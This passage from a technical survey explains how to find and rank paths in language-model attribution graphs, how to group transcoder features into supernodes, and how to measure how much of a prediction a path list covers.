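The search is exact because a partial path is dropped from a node's list only when at least *k* others at that node are as strong or stronger. Any route from the node to the logit can also extend those *k* paths, and the resulting full paths will be at least as strong as the one through the dropped path. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to *k* times the number of edges.

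A threshold search works backward from the logit and finds every path with a strength of at least τ. It begins at y with a strength of 1, extends each partial path by one edge at a time, and drops any that fall below τ. Shares never exceed 1, so a partial path can't regain strength once it has dropped below the threshold, and the search misses nothing that qualifies. This is the search on the small graph with τ = 0.1:

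| Edges so far | Kept, still incomplete | Kept, complete | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f3→y (0.625), f1→y (0.250), f2→y (0.125) | – | – |
| 2 | f1→f3→y (0.313), f2→f3→y (0.234) | e1→f1→y (0.188), e2→f2→y (0.100) | r→f3→y (0.078), r→f1→y (0.063), e1→f2→y (0.025) |
| 3 | – | e1→f1→f3→y (0.234), e2→f2→f3→y (0.188) | r→f1→f3→y (0.078), e1→f2→f3→y (0.047) |

The four remaining embedding paths account for 0.709 of the 0.781 that comes from embeddings, a coverage of 91%. We get the 0.781 from the influence matrix, so we can calculate the coverage without finding the paths we dropped.

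All path strengths add up to 1, so at most 1/τ paths can have a strength of τ or more, which here means at most ten. The same limit applies to the partial paths of any given length. With τ = 0.001, the search never keeps more than 1,000 partial paths of one length, however large the graph is.

We can use a *k*-best search to list a certain number of paths, or a threshold search to list every path above a certain strength. The results differ greatly when influence is spread over many paths. If all the edges in the ten-layer graph had equal weights, every path would have a strength of about 10^−13. A *k*-best search would still return *k* paths, which might look like an explanation even though they were chosen arbitrarily from a tie. A threshold search would return nothing, which is a better result because no path stands out.

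### Searching by signed contribution

Both searches rely on shares that lie between 0 and 1. Signed contributions multiply by rates, which can be larger than 1 or negative.

The threshold search can miss paths when rates exceed 1. Suppose we want every path that adds at least 1.2 to the logit. The partial path f2→y contributes 1.0, so the search would drop it. But extending it back to e2 multiplies its contribution by 4/3, so the full path contributes 1.33. The number of large contributions also isn't limited to 1/τ, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

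Standard shortest-path methods have a similar problem. They add distances, whereas path strength is a product of shares. Taking minus the logarithm of each share turns the product into a sum, so the strongest path becomes the shortest one. A share of 1 becomes a distance of 0, and a share of 0.5 becomes 0.69. Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual choice for such problems, requires that no distance be negative, but a rate above 1 gives a negative distance, and a negative rate has no real logarithm.

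The k-best search works with rates above 1, since multiplying a whole list by 4/3 doesn't change its order, but negative rates reverse the order. Suppose two partial paths contribute +2 and −3 to a feature. If the next edge has a rate of −0.5, their contributions become −1 and +1.5. A search that kept only the +2 path would have discarded the path that ends up positive.

The solution is to store two lists at each node, the *k* most positive partial paths and the *k* most negative. Paths extended along an edge with a positive rate stay in the same list, and those extended along an edge with a negative rate move to the other. This makes the search exact again with about twice the computation. The search then finds the strongest paths against the prediction as well as those for it.

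### One algorithm for several questions

Counting paths, summing their strengths and finding the strongest one all use the same recursion with different arithmetic. Du and colleagues develop this idea for backpropagation, the algorithm that computes a network's gradients during training.

By the chain rule, a gradient is a sum over paths, but backpropagation computes it without listing them. It gives the output node a value of 1 and works backwards. At each edge, it multiplies the later node's value by the derivative along the edge and adds the result to the earlier node's value. This works because multiplication distributes over addition. Since *ab* + *ac* = *a*(*b* + *c*), the algorithm can add up paths first and multiply by the factor they share afterwards.

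Any other pair of operations that has this property and a few simpler ones can replace addition and multiplication. Mathematicians call such a system a semiring. The amount of computation stays proportional to the number of edges, apart from any extra work the new operations need.

| How to combine paths that meet | How to extend a path | Weight on each edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Multiply | 1 | Number of paths |
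| Add | Multiply | Share | Total strength |
| Take the larger | Multiply | Share | Strength of the strongest path |
| Merge lists, keep the best *k* | Multiply each entry | Share | The *k* strongest paths |

To recover the strongest path, the algorithm also has to record which edge supplied the larger value at each node. Du and colleagues implemented the "take the larger" version and left the top-*k* version to future work. They define the version they implemented over all real numbers, but multiplication distributes over taking the larger value only when the multiplier isn't negative. With signed derivatives, the algorithm therefore has to track the smallest value as well as the largest. Du and colleagues mention using absolute values as a variant.

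The method also computes the entropy of the paths, which measures how widely the total is spread across them. Each edge carries a pair of numbers, |w| and |w| log |w|. Pairs add entry by entry, and ⟨a, b⟩ times ⟨c, d⟩ gives ⟨ac, ad + bc⟩. One backward pass then produces Z, the sum of the absolute path products, and S, the sum of each absolute product times its logarithm. The entropy is log Z − S/Z.

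For path strengths, Z is 1. The nine paths in the small graph have an entropy of 2.01, the same as 7.4 equally strong paths. A researcher can therefore use the entropy to check, before searching, whether a short list of paths could cover much of the graph.

Du and colleagues first tested the strongest-path method on a one-layer transformer that they trained to tell whether the first number in a sequence appears again later. A natural solution is for attention to compare the first number's query with the other numbers' keys, and the strongest gradient did run through the keys of the repeated number. They then applied the method to a six-layer BERT, using 670 sentences in which it had to choose the right form of a verb. In the last layer, 76% of the top-path gradient for the subject went through the keys. An attribution graph would leave out this route because it freezes the attention patterns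 that keys and queries produce.

They also expected harder tasks to give higher entropy, reasoning that a model would need more of its paths to solve them. Instead, entropy seemed to fall as difficulty rose on two-way classification tasks, and another family of tasks showed something closer to a U-shape. So entropy is useful for describing how spread out a graph is, but it's a poor guide to how hard the model's task was.

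All three versions ran more slowly in practice than the theory suggests. Running them all on a single sentence could take several minutes, partly because Du and colleagues had to write their own software for computing derivatives.

### Lessons from graph neural networks

Researchers who study graph neural networks have already built top-*k* searches. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes, and in each layer every node collects information from its neighbours. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, along which information can travel. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents a search for the walks that matter most to a prediction.

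At the level of single neurons, a walk's score is a product of factors, like a path's. Some factors are negative, so Xiong and colleagues search for the walks with the largest absolute scores and discard the negative ones until they have enough positive ones. When they set the scoring rule to favour positive weights, more than half of the top walks were positive, so they rarely had to find more than twice as many as they wanted. The signed contributions in an attribution graph have no such setting, so the same method could take longer there.

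The algorithm finds the top *k* walks without storing *k* entries per node. After finding the best walk, it groups all the others by the node where they first depart from it. The best walk in each group is a candidate for second place. The algorithm takes the best candidate, divides its group in the same way, and repeats. The user doesn't have to choose *k* beforehand and can stop whenever the list is long enough.

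Finding the strongest walks is harder for whole nodes than for single neurons, because each node contains many neurons and a walk's score is the sum over all the routes through them. The best neuron-level walk may not lie on the best node-level walk, since many weak routes can together outscore one strong route. Xiong and colleagues approximate the search by averaging over the neurons in each node. They tested this method on a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people, using a four-layer network that predicted who would be infected. The true chain of infection was among the top five walks in 94% of cases. Finding the best walk took 0.14 seconds on a laptop processor, and finding the top 1,000 took 86 seconds. They estimated that checking every walk would take over 3,000 years.

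*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey et al., 2025) describes the basic version of this search as the textbook longest-path algorithm for a graph without cycles. The paper also proposes a variant without the averaging. On the paper's own version of the epidemic task, the variant recovered 99.07% of the true paths, compared with 91.12% for the approximation, in about the same time.

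The variant is presented as exact, but it may not be. A partial walk to a node has a value for each neuron, and which of two partial walks is better can depend on which neurons matter later. So the argument that shows a k-best search is exact for single features doesn't cover this case. The same problem arises in an attribution graph when researchers treat a group of features as one node.

### Searching a pruned graph

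Pruning a graph before searching it can remove strong paths. With the 80% threshold, the pruning algorithm keeps only f3, f1, e1 and the logit from the small graph. Adding f2 would bring the running total to 80.1%, just over the limit, so the algorithm removes f2, along with e2 and r. This eliminates the path e2→f2→f3→y, which has the largest signed contribution and is tied for second in strength. Exempting the embeddings from pruning would not preserve this path, because e2 reaches the logit only through f2.

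Pruning can also change the scores of the surviving paths. If we recalculate the shares on the smaller graph, as the pseudocode does before it scores edges, e1→f1→f3→y rises from 0.234 to 0.714 and e1→f1→y from 0.188 to 0.286. The two strengths now add up to 1, so the graph appears to explain everything, although these paths account for only 42% of the original total. Keeping the original shares and treating the missing share as error avoids this problem. Ameisen and colleagues do this when calculating replacement and completeness scores for pruned graphs.

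Pruning is less likely to remove a strong path from a large graph than from this small one, which has only six nodes besides the logit. In a graph with thousands of nodes, the ones near the cut-off usually have very little influence each. We can easily check how strong the removed paths could be. A path can't be stronger than the influence of any node on it, so the highest influence among the removed nodes is an upper limit on the strength of any path lost to pruning. In the small graph this limit is 0.359, which is far too high to ignore.

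This also makes it safe to prune the graph before a threshold search, provided that pruning removes only nodes with an influence below τ and edges with a score below τ, and keeps the original shares. No path with a strength of τ or more can pass through the removed nodes or edges. With τ = 0.1, pruning the small graph removes the edges r→f3 and e1→f2 but no nodes, and the search still finds the same four paths.

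With current tools, users have to do most of this themselves. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues prunes by node and edge influence, but users follow a path in its viewer by clicking from node to node, which is a greedy search done by hand. Hanna and colleagues don't describe a command that lists or ranks whole paths. But the library returns the full matrix of edge weights, so a researcher can run either search on it with a short script.

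## Grouping features so that paths can be read

An exact search can still return a list that is hard to read, because many of its paths repeat the same idea. Suppose a prediction depends on three steps, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin", and the graph has ten near-duplicate features for each step. Choosing one feature per step gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 paths, all with the same description.

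The repetition also distorts the ranking. If the idea accounts for half of the total path strength, split equally among its 1,000 paths, each path has a strength of only 0.0005. An unrelated path with a strength of 0.01 would rank above all of them, although the idea as a whole is 50 times stronger.

### Why features repeat

One cause is feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a reader would expect one broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and features tended to be narrower in larger CLTs. A smaller CLT might split concepts less, but it would also capture less of the model's computation.

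A related problem is feature absorption, where a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs. For example, a feature for US cities might be active for every city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. Paths for Dallas and New York would then pass through different features even if the model treats the two cities alike.

The other main cause is amplification, in which similar features activate each other in layer after layer. In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially across layers. Normalisation divides by its size, so an early layer's output counts for less and less. Heimersheim and Turner, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, observed this growth in GPT-2 and two other model families. They conjectured that the growth lets new information outweigh old information without the model having to delete it. A model that still needs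 "Copenhagen" many layers later would then have to keep strengthening it. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each layer that does this, so the graph contains a chain of copies.

Chains of copies of a feature also increase the number of paths. If seven copies in successive layers each feed all the later ones, a path from the first to the last can visit or skip each of the five in between, which gives 2^5 = 32 paths.

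### Shorter chains with cross-layer transcoders

One CLT feature can replace a chain of per-layer transcoder features because it writes to every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two types of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". The per-layer graph had a path of length 7 that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features, and the CLT graph collapsed them all into features in layer 1. This fits the earlier figures for average path length, which were 3.7 edges with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with CLTs.

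Shorter chains are also less likely to break. If a transcoder misses one feature in an amplification chain, the path ends at an error node instead of the prompt. In another pair of graphs, the completeness score, which is the influence-weighted share of nodes' inputs that comes from features and embeddings, was almost the same: 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders. But the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Path length can roughly account for this gap. If 80% of the strength survives each edge, about 60% survives 2.3 edges, and if 78% survives each edge, about 40% survives 3.7. (This is only a rough check, since it applies one average to every path.)

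However, the shorter chain may hide steps that the model takes. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model has them too, the CLT is unfaithful to its mechanism.

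The per-layer graph may also be wrong. Perturbing the two kinds of replacement model produced changes whose directions matched those in the original model about equally well. A CLT is therefore better for finding which concepts matter, but its path lengths are poor evidence of how many steps the original model took.

### Supernodes

CLTs remove many of the copies across layers, but they still split features. Researchers therefore group related features that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode, which they treat as one node. In the acronym example with "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's initial D matters. The three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so grouping them loses little.

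Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the logits, or have similar incoming and outgoing edges. They choose the criterion based on the claim they want to make about the prompt. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. A feature in the group can have unrelated meanings in other contexts. For example, their group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

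They calculate the edge from a source group S to a target group T with a weighted average:

edge(S→T) = Σ ext(t) × [Σ share(s→t)] / Σ ext(t)

The inner sum runs over the members *s* of S, and the outer sums run over the members *t* of T. Share(s→t) is the normalised edge weight, as in path strength. Ext(t), which the original formula calls "frac_external", is most naturally read as the share of *t*'s input that comes from outside T. The edge from S to T is then a weighted average of the share of input that each member of T receives from S, with more weight on members that get more of their input from outside T.

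For example, suppose a Texas group has two features. The first gets 0.6 of its input from Dallas features and 0.4 from other nodes outside the group. The second gets 0.8 from the first Texas feature, 0.1 from Dallas features and 0.1 from elsewhere. Their weights are 1.0 and 0.2, so the edge from the Dallas group is (1.0 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2 ≈ 0.52. A plain average would give 0.35, which is misleadingly low because the second feature gets most of its Dallas information through the first.

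### Routes that grouping invents

These edges summarize well where each group gets its input, but multiplying their weights along a path can give wrong answers. Suppose a graph has only two paths, e1→g1→h1 and e2→g2→h2, every edge has a share of 1, and we merge g1 and g2 into a group G. The formula gives e1→G a weight of 0.5, because one of G's two members gets all its input from e1 and the other gets none. The edge G→h2 has a weight of 1, because all of h2's input comes from G. Multiplying the two weights suggests a path from e1 to h2 with a strength of 0.5, although no such path exists.

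| Route | Product of grouped edges | Sum of member paths |
|---|---|---|
| e1→G→h1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| e2→G→h2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| e1→G→h2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| e2→G→h1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In a real prompt, e1 and e2 might be "Dallas" and "Oakland", with g1 and g2 as features for their states and h1 and h2 as features that promote "Austin" and "Sacramento". Putting both state features in a reasonable-seeming group called "US states" would make it look as if Dallas helps to produce Sacramento as much as it helps to produce Austin.

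The remedy is to score a grouped path by adding up the strengths of the individual paths inside it:

strength(e→G→h) = Σ share(e→g) × share(g→h), summed over the members *g* of G

For longer paths, we add up the products for every possible choice of members. We can do this without listing every path by summing path strengths node by node, as before, using only the members of each group in turn. With ten features at each of three steps, this takes a little over 200 multiplications instead of calculating 1,000 paths separately. The members have to stay separate until the end because averaging them at each step creates the false routes.

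Multiplying grouped edges can also distort routes that do exist. In the small graph from earlier, with two embeddings and three features, we can merge f1 and f2 into a group F. Adding the member paths gives e1→F→f3→y a strength of 0.281 and e2→F→f3→y a strength of 0.188. Multiplying the grouped edges gives 0.475 × 0.875 × 0.625 ≈ 0.260 and 0.400 × 0.875 × 0.625 ≈ 0.219, which makes the two embeddings look more alike than they are. (The two pairs have different sums because the error node r also feeds F, and its route falls from 0.078 to 0.068.)

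Signed contributions add up in the same way, but they can cancel within a group. The two paths in e1→F→f3→y contribute +2.50 and −0.83, for a total of 1.67. Listing the positive and negative parts separately is useful because a total near zero could mean either that the group's members contribute very little or that their contributions cancel.

Grouping can also create loops. Edges between individual features only run from earlier layers to later ones, but the alternating chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features becomes a loop if we group the features by place. The influence calculation and the searches described earlier rely on a graph without loops, so we should run them on the individual features and group the results afterwards. If a path visits several members of the same group in a row, we can count them as one visit. Each path then has exactly one grouped description, and the strengths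 of all the grouped paths still add up to 1.

### Automatic grouping

Grouping by hand is slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried automated strategies, such as clustering features by their decoder vectors or by their connections in the graph, but concluded that no automated method was sufficient for the range of groupings they needed. Three methods published since then use other information: how features respond to new prompts, what they do across a set of prompts, and written descriptions of them.

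#### Probe prompting

The first method, probe prompting, dates from November 2025. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, apply it to a CLT for Gemma-2 2B. It works as follows:

1. Keep the most influential features, up to 95% of cumulative influence.
2. Have a language model pick out the main concepts in the prompt and write four or five short probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
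3. Run the probes and record where each feature is most active and how concentrated its activity is.
4. Use fixed thresholds to give each feature one of four roles. It can detect a single token, detect a family of related tokens, respond diffusely to a relationship, or promote a particular output.
5. Name the feature after the relevant content word, and merge features that have the same role and name.

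One feature in the Dallas graph shows why the probes help. On the original prompt, it is active on "is", so it could be a detector for that word. On the probes, it is most active on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital". The method therefore labels it "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes and scores 0.30. The higher score doesn't show that the automatic groups are better, because the score counts features outside the groups as errors and the automatic version includes over 20 times as many features.

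Birardi and Paulo also tested the groups by suppressing those for one answer, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the new answer appeared in the model's output. They ran 44,596 of these swaps, including controls with random features matched for number and layer.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Probe-prompting groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
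| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The difference from random features is too large to be chance. High influence doesn't explain it either, since swapping top-ranked features with the same total influence worked on only 4.2% of the state pairs. But the success rates in the table reflect the best of seven group combinations for each pair, after a search over amplification strengths. With the combination and strength both fixed, the best rate for state capitals was 43.6%. The random controls used the same search over strengths, but only three sets of features per pair.

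The comparison with human grouping is much smaller. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38. Only the target groups differed, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs by hand. This suggests the automatic groups are about as good as the human ones for steering on this prompt. Birardi and Paulo didn't compare their method with other ways of clustering features. They also tuned its thresholds on pilot examples without testing how much the results depend on those thresholds.

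#### Grouping by inputs and outputs

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although its method would also work on transcoder features. It gives each neuron an input profile (how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron's activation) and an output profile (how much the neuron contributes to each of the top logits). For each prompt, it measures how similar two neurons' profiles are, sets negative similarities to zero, and combines the input similarity *a* and the output similarity *b* with a harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b). It averages the result over all the prompts where both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into tightly connected groups.

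The harmonic mean is useful for reading paths because it is zero if either similarity is zero. In the example with two separate paths, g1 and g2 depend on different embeddings, so their input similarity is zero and there is no reason to merge them. An ordinary mean could still be fairly high if they had similar effects on the output.

On a set of state-capital prompts with 64 clusters, 0.0% of pairs of neurons within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the logits, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a common clustering method. The clusters were also much more even in size than those from k-means. But their silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.19. Many neurons therefore sit near a boundary and could move to another cluster if the number of clusters changed. Arora and colleagues choose this number by hand.

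Language models then label the clusters. One model proposes descriptions, and another predicts the profiles from each description. On eight groups that people had chosen, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about the same as an expert's (average correlation 0.77 versus 0.78), and the descriptions of outputs scored higher (0.81 versus 0.65). However, the automatic labels had an advantage because each was the highest-scoring of 20 attempts on the same measure.

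Some clusters had the expected effects when Arora and colleagues set the neurons in them to zero. Removing a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Removing a cluster for the first token of a capital city's name made "Texas" the top answer, as if the model had stopped at the intermediate step. Most of the other clusters made little difference to the top answers when removed.

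#### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues use the simplest approach. GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on five texts that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

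The automatic groups were compared with human groups from 15 graphs that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library. In one test, a language model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups made from the top 50 features, 67% for human groups and 22% for random ones. In a second test, which used texts that activate the features, the automatic and human groups tied at 82%. The first test favours the automatic method because that method groups features by their descriptions. People may have grouped features by their role on the prompt, even when the descriptions differed.

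The method also found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Patel and colleagues point out that the method ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the edges between features. Two features with the same description could therefore end up in one group even if they lie on separate paths.

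All three methods can recover the Texas step in the Dallas example, so automatic grouping now works for at least some simple prompts. This doesn't overturn the conclusion of Ameisen and colleagues, who needed groupings for a much wider range of claims, including some about arithmetic. The tests of these methods also focus on labels, clusters and steering, which don't establish that a grouped graph has the right routes. We can check the routes by comparing each grouped path's summed strength with the product of its grouped edges. A large gap means that at least one group combines features with different sources or destinations, and we should split that group before reading the path as a sequence of steps.

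## How many paths are enough

Grouping shortens a path list, but we still have to decide how many paths to include. We could call a list long enough if it holds most of the path strength in the graph, if its parts can reproduce the prediction without the rest of the model, or if a reader can use it to predict what the model will do. A list can pass one of these tests and fail another, so "these paths explain the prediction" is a vague claim until we know which test the list passed.

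### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the total embedding-to-logit path strength that the listed paths hold. For the *k* strongest paths,

coverage(k) = (S1 + S2 + … + Sk) / R

where S1 is the strength of the strongest path from an embedding, S2 that of the next, and so on. R is the strength of all such paths together, which is the replacement score. In the small graph with two embeddings and three features, the three strongest of the six embedding paths have strengths of 0.234, 0.188 and 0.188. They add up to 0.609, and dividing by the replacement score of 0.781 gives a coverage of 78%.

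We could do the same calculation with signed contributions, dividing by 7.50, the net contribution of all six embedding paths. The table shows both versions, with paths ranked by strength in one column and by absolute contribution in the other.

| Paths listed | Coverage by strength | Signed total as a share of the net |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 2 | 54% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 98% |
| 4 | 91% | 116% |
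| 5 | 97% | 104% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

The four largest contributions add up to 116% of the net because all four are positive and the sum leaves out the two negative paths. The 98% after three paths is also misleading, because the three paths left out have sizable contributions (+1.33, −0.83 and −0.33) that nearly cancel.

Cancellation like this also occurs in trained networks. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) studied a small classifier of handwritten digits. One neuron in its first hidden layer was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". There are 16,384 paths from that neuron to the score. Their positive and negative contributions were about as large as for digits where the neuron had a big net effect, but here they cancelled, so a signed total would have hidden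 them.

Coverage by strength never falls as we add paths and never exceeds 100%, so it is the better number for deciding when to stop.

### How spread out the paths are

Whether a short list can reach high coverage depends on how evenly the strength is spread. The effective number of paths measures this. It is the exponential of the entropy:

N = exp(−Σ p log p), where p = S / R for each embedding path

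N equals *n* when *n* paths are equally strong, and is close to 1 when one path has nearly all the strength. The six embedding paths in the small graph have an effective number of about 4.9. The 7.4 given earlier also counted the three paths from the error node. *CRISP* (2026) uses the same measure for attention weights, calls it "effective support size", and credits it to a 1966 paper by Campbell.

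A lower effective number usually means that we need fewer paths to reach a given coverage, but not always. Suppose one path holds half the strength and 1,000 tiny paths share the other half equally. The effective number is about 63, yet the one strong path gives 50% coverage. Ten equal paths have an effective number of 10, but we need five of them to reach 50%. A high effective number therefore only suggests that we may need many paths, and we still have to compute the coverage.

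Strength can spread over many paths within a few steps. If every node has ten inputs and paths have three steps, there are 1,000 paths. If each node's ten inputs contribute equally, each path holds 0.1% of the strength, and 80% coverage takes 800 paths. The table compares this with cases where one input dominates and the other nine share the rest equally.

| Share of each node's input from its main source | Strongest path | Effective number | Paths for 50% coverage | Paths for 80% coverage |
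|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (all equal) | 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 800 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 216 | 28 | 223 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 5.1 | 1 | 9 |

In the middle row, every node has one main source, nine times as large as any other, so a reader clicking through the graph would find an obvious route. But that route holds only an eighth of the strength, and 80% coverage takes 223 paths. Each node's inputs are as spread out as six equal inputs would be, and the effective number of inputs multiplies over the three steps to give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 effective paths.

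For the same reason, graphs with shorter paths need fewer paths to reach a given coverage. Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths, so they should also reduce the number needed, as long as they don't increase the number of inputs to each node.

Grouping features into supernodes also raises coverage. In the small graph, merging f1 and f2 leaves four routes from the embeddings. The top three hold 87% of the embedding strength, compared with 78% for the top three individual paths, and the effective number falls to 3.8. This is a fair gain if the merged features have the same function, but otherwise it comes only from coarser labels. Merging all the embeddings and all the features would give a single, uninformative route with 100% coverage. Coverage figures for grouped lists are therefore comparable only if the groups are equally fine-grained.

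### Strength that starts at error nodes

Coverage is the selected paths' share of the strength that starts at embeddings, so it excludes strength that starts at error nodes. In the small graph, the top three paths hold 78% of the embedding strength but only 61% of all the strength that reaches the logit. The second figure is the coverage multiplied by the replacement score.

The correction can be large in real graphs. In the two graphs from Ameisen and colleagues compared earlier, a list with 80% coverage would hold 49% of all the path strength in the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder (replacement score 0.61) and 30% in the one built with per-layer transcoders (0.37). Even a complete list of the embedding paths in the per-layer graph would leave out most of the strength. Both scores are for a single example, a text about patent examiners that the model completes with "telephone",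 so we shouldn't treat them as averages over the 260 text samples that Ameisen and colleagues used to evaluate graphs.

The completeness score can't replace this correction because it measures only one step at a time. A node scores well if its inputs are mostly features, even if those features in turn depend on errors. A path list has to connect all the way back to the prompt, so the replacement score is the one to report with coverage.

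A graph with a high replacement score may still need a long list of paths. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares several designs of cross-layer transcoder. The one with JumpReLU features ranked second on replacement score but reconstructed the MLP outputs worst. The paper's explanation is that this design had 452 active features per token, which gave influence more feature paths through the graph. If so, adding many weak paths can raise a transcoder's replacement score, but it would also lower the coverage of any list of fixed length.

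### What researchers have measured

The closest thing to a published trade-off between graph size and explanation measures size in nodes rather than paths. Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four thresholds. The prompt was the made-up name "The International Advanced Security Group" followed by an opening bracket and "IA", which the model completes with "SG". Everything removed by pruning counts as error in the completeness scores.

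| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The gains from adding nodes shrink quickly. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises the score by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04. This result favors small graphs, but it comes from one short acronym prompt with a simple structure.

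The completeness score doesn't determine how many paths are needed. If the 55 nodes of the default graph formed five fully connected layers of 11, about 161,000 paths would run through them. Because completeness is measured over single steps, the share of strength on unbroken paths will usually be lower than the score. If 70% of the strength survived each edge and the average path had 2.3 edges, as in unpruned graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, about 44% would trace back to the prompt. This estimate is rough, but it shows that a completeness score of 0.70 doesn't imply 70% coverage.

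Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much influence travels along paths with at most ℓ edges. They added up the strength of all such paths from embeddings to logits and divided by the replacement score. This is a form of coverage that orders paths by length instead of strength. In the small graph, the three two-edge paths account for 40% of the embedding strength, and adding the three-edge paths brings the total to 100%. The measure shows how long the paths a reader considers need to be, but a limit of three or four edges could still include millions of paths.

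Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how coverage changes with the number of paths in a language model's attribution graph. Coverage would have to rise very steeply for a short list of paths to be enough. In a digit classifier like the one that Liu and colleagues studied, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 128 neurons, about 1.6 billion paths lead to each digit's score. Even if 0.1% of them supplied half of the score, that would be 1.6 million paths. The score might be concentrated in far fewer paths in a graph built from sparse features, but nobody can say how few without measuring coverage.

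Finding the strongest paths in an attribution graph wouldn't be hard. Liu and colleagues built a search that returns the strongest paths in order without scoring all of them, and they ran it on a laptop for a network with about 10^28 paths. Their task was harder because they averaged each path's contribution over a range of inputs, which rules out the simple *k*-best search. The simple search works on an attribution graph because the graph's edge weights are fixed.

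We can get a lower limit on the number of paths from their last edges. Every path enters the logit through exactly one edge, so *k* paths use at most *k* of those edges and can't hold more strength than the *k* largest of them combined. If it takes at least 100 incoming edges to account for 90% of the logit's input, then it takes at least 100 paths to hold 90% of the total strength.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a related count, n90, for 11 language models. It is based on how much individual components, such as neurons and parts of attention, contribute directly to a prediction. Judging by its name, n90 appears to be the number of components that supply 90% of the direct contribution. The count was 30 for OPT 125M, 77 for the smallest GPT-2, 95 for Llama-3.2 1B and 327 for Mistral 7B. Larger models tended to need more components, with exceptions such as Gemma-3 1B, which needed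 193 while the 3B Llama model needed 153.

If the components were nodes in an attribution graph, a list covering 90% of the strength would need at least that many paths, and probably far more, since each component has many inputs. Transcoder features might give lower counts. But the lists of three to ten paths that people like to read would fall well short of 90% on any of these models.

The same study found that between 71% and 82% of the distinct components in these sets appeared in only one prediction. A long list for one prompt may therefore be of little use for understanding the next one.

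### Running the listed parts alone

Low coverage would matter less if the listed parts could produce the prediction by themselves. To test this, researchers keep those parts, replace the others with something uninformative, and check the output. If the prediction stays the same, the listed parts are sufficient.

High coverage doesn't guarantee sufficiency, because features have thresholds. Suppose we keep only the edges on the three strongest paths of the small graph, which have 78% coverage. Feature f1 then receives 3 from e1 but loses the 1 it got from the error node. If all the features stay active, the logit is 7.33, close to the original 8. But if f1's threshold is 3.5, f1 switches off, which removes two of the three paths, and the logit drops to 3.33, or 42% of the original.

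Ameisen and colleagues chose not to run this test on the simplified diagrams in their case studies because the diagrams often leave out "boring" parts that the prediction needs, such as features that recognise an addition prompt as a maths problem. Leaving these out is reasonable in a diagram meant to show the interesting steps, but it means we can't treat the diagrams as complete mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work could compare families of prompts and leave out only features that appear in all of them, which would at least make the omissions systematic.

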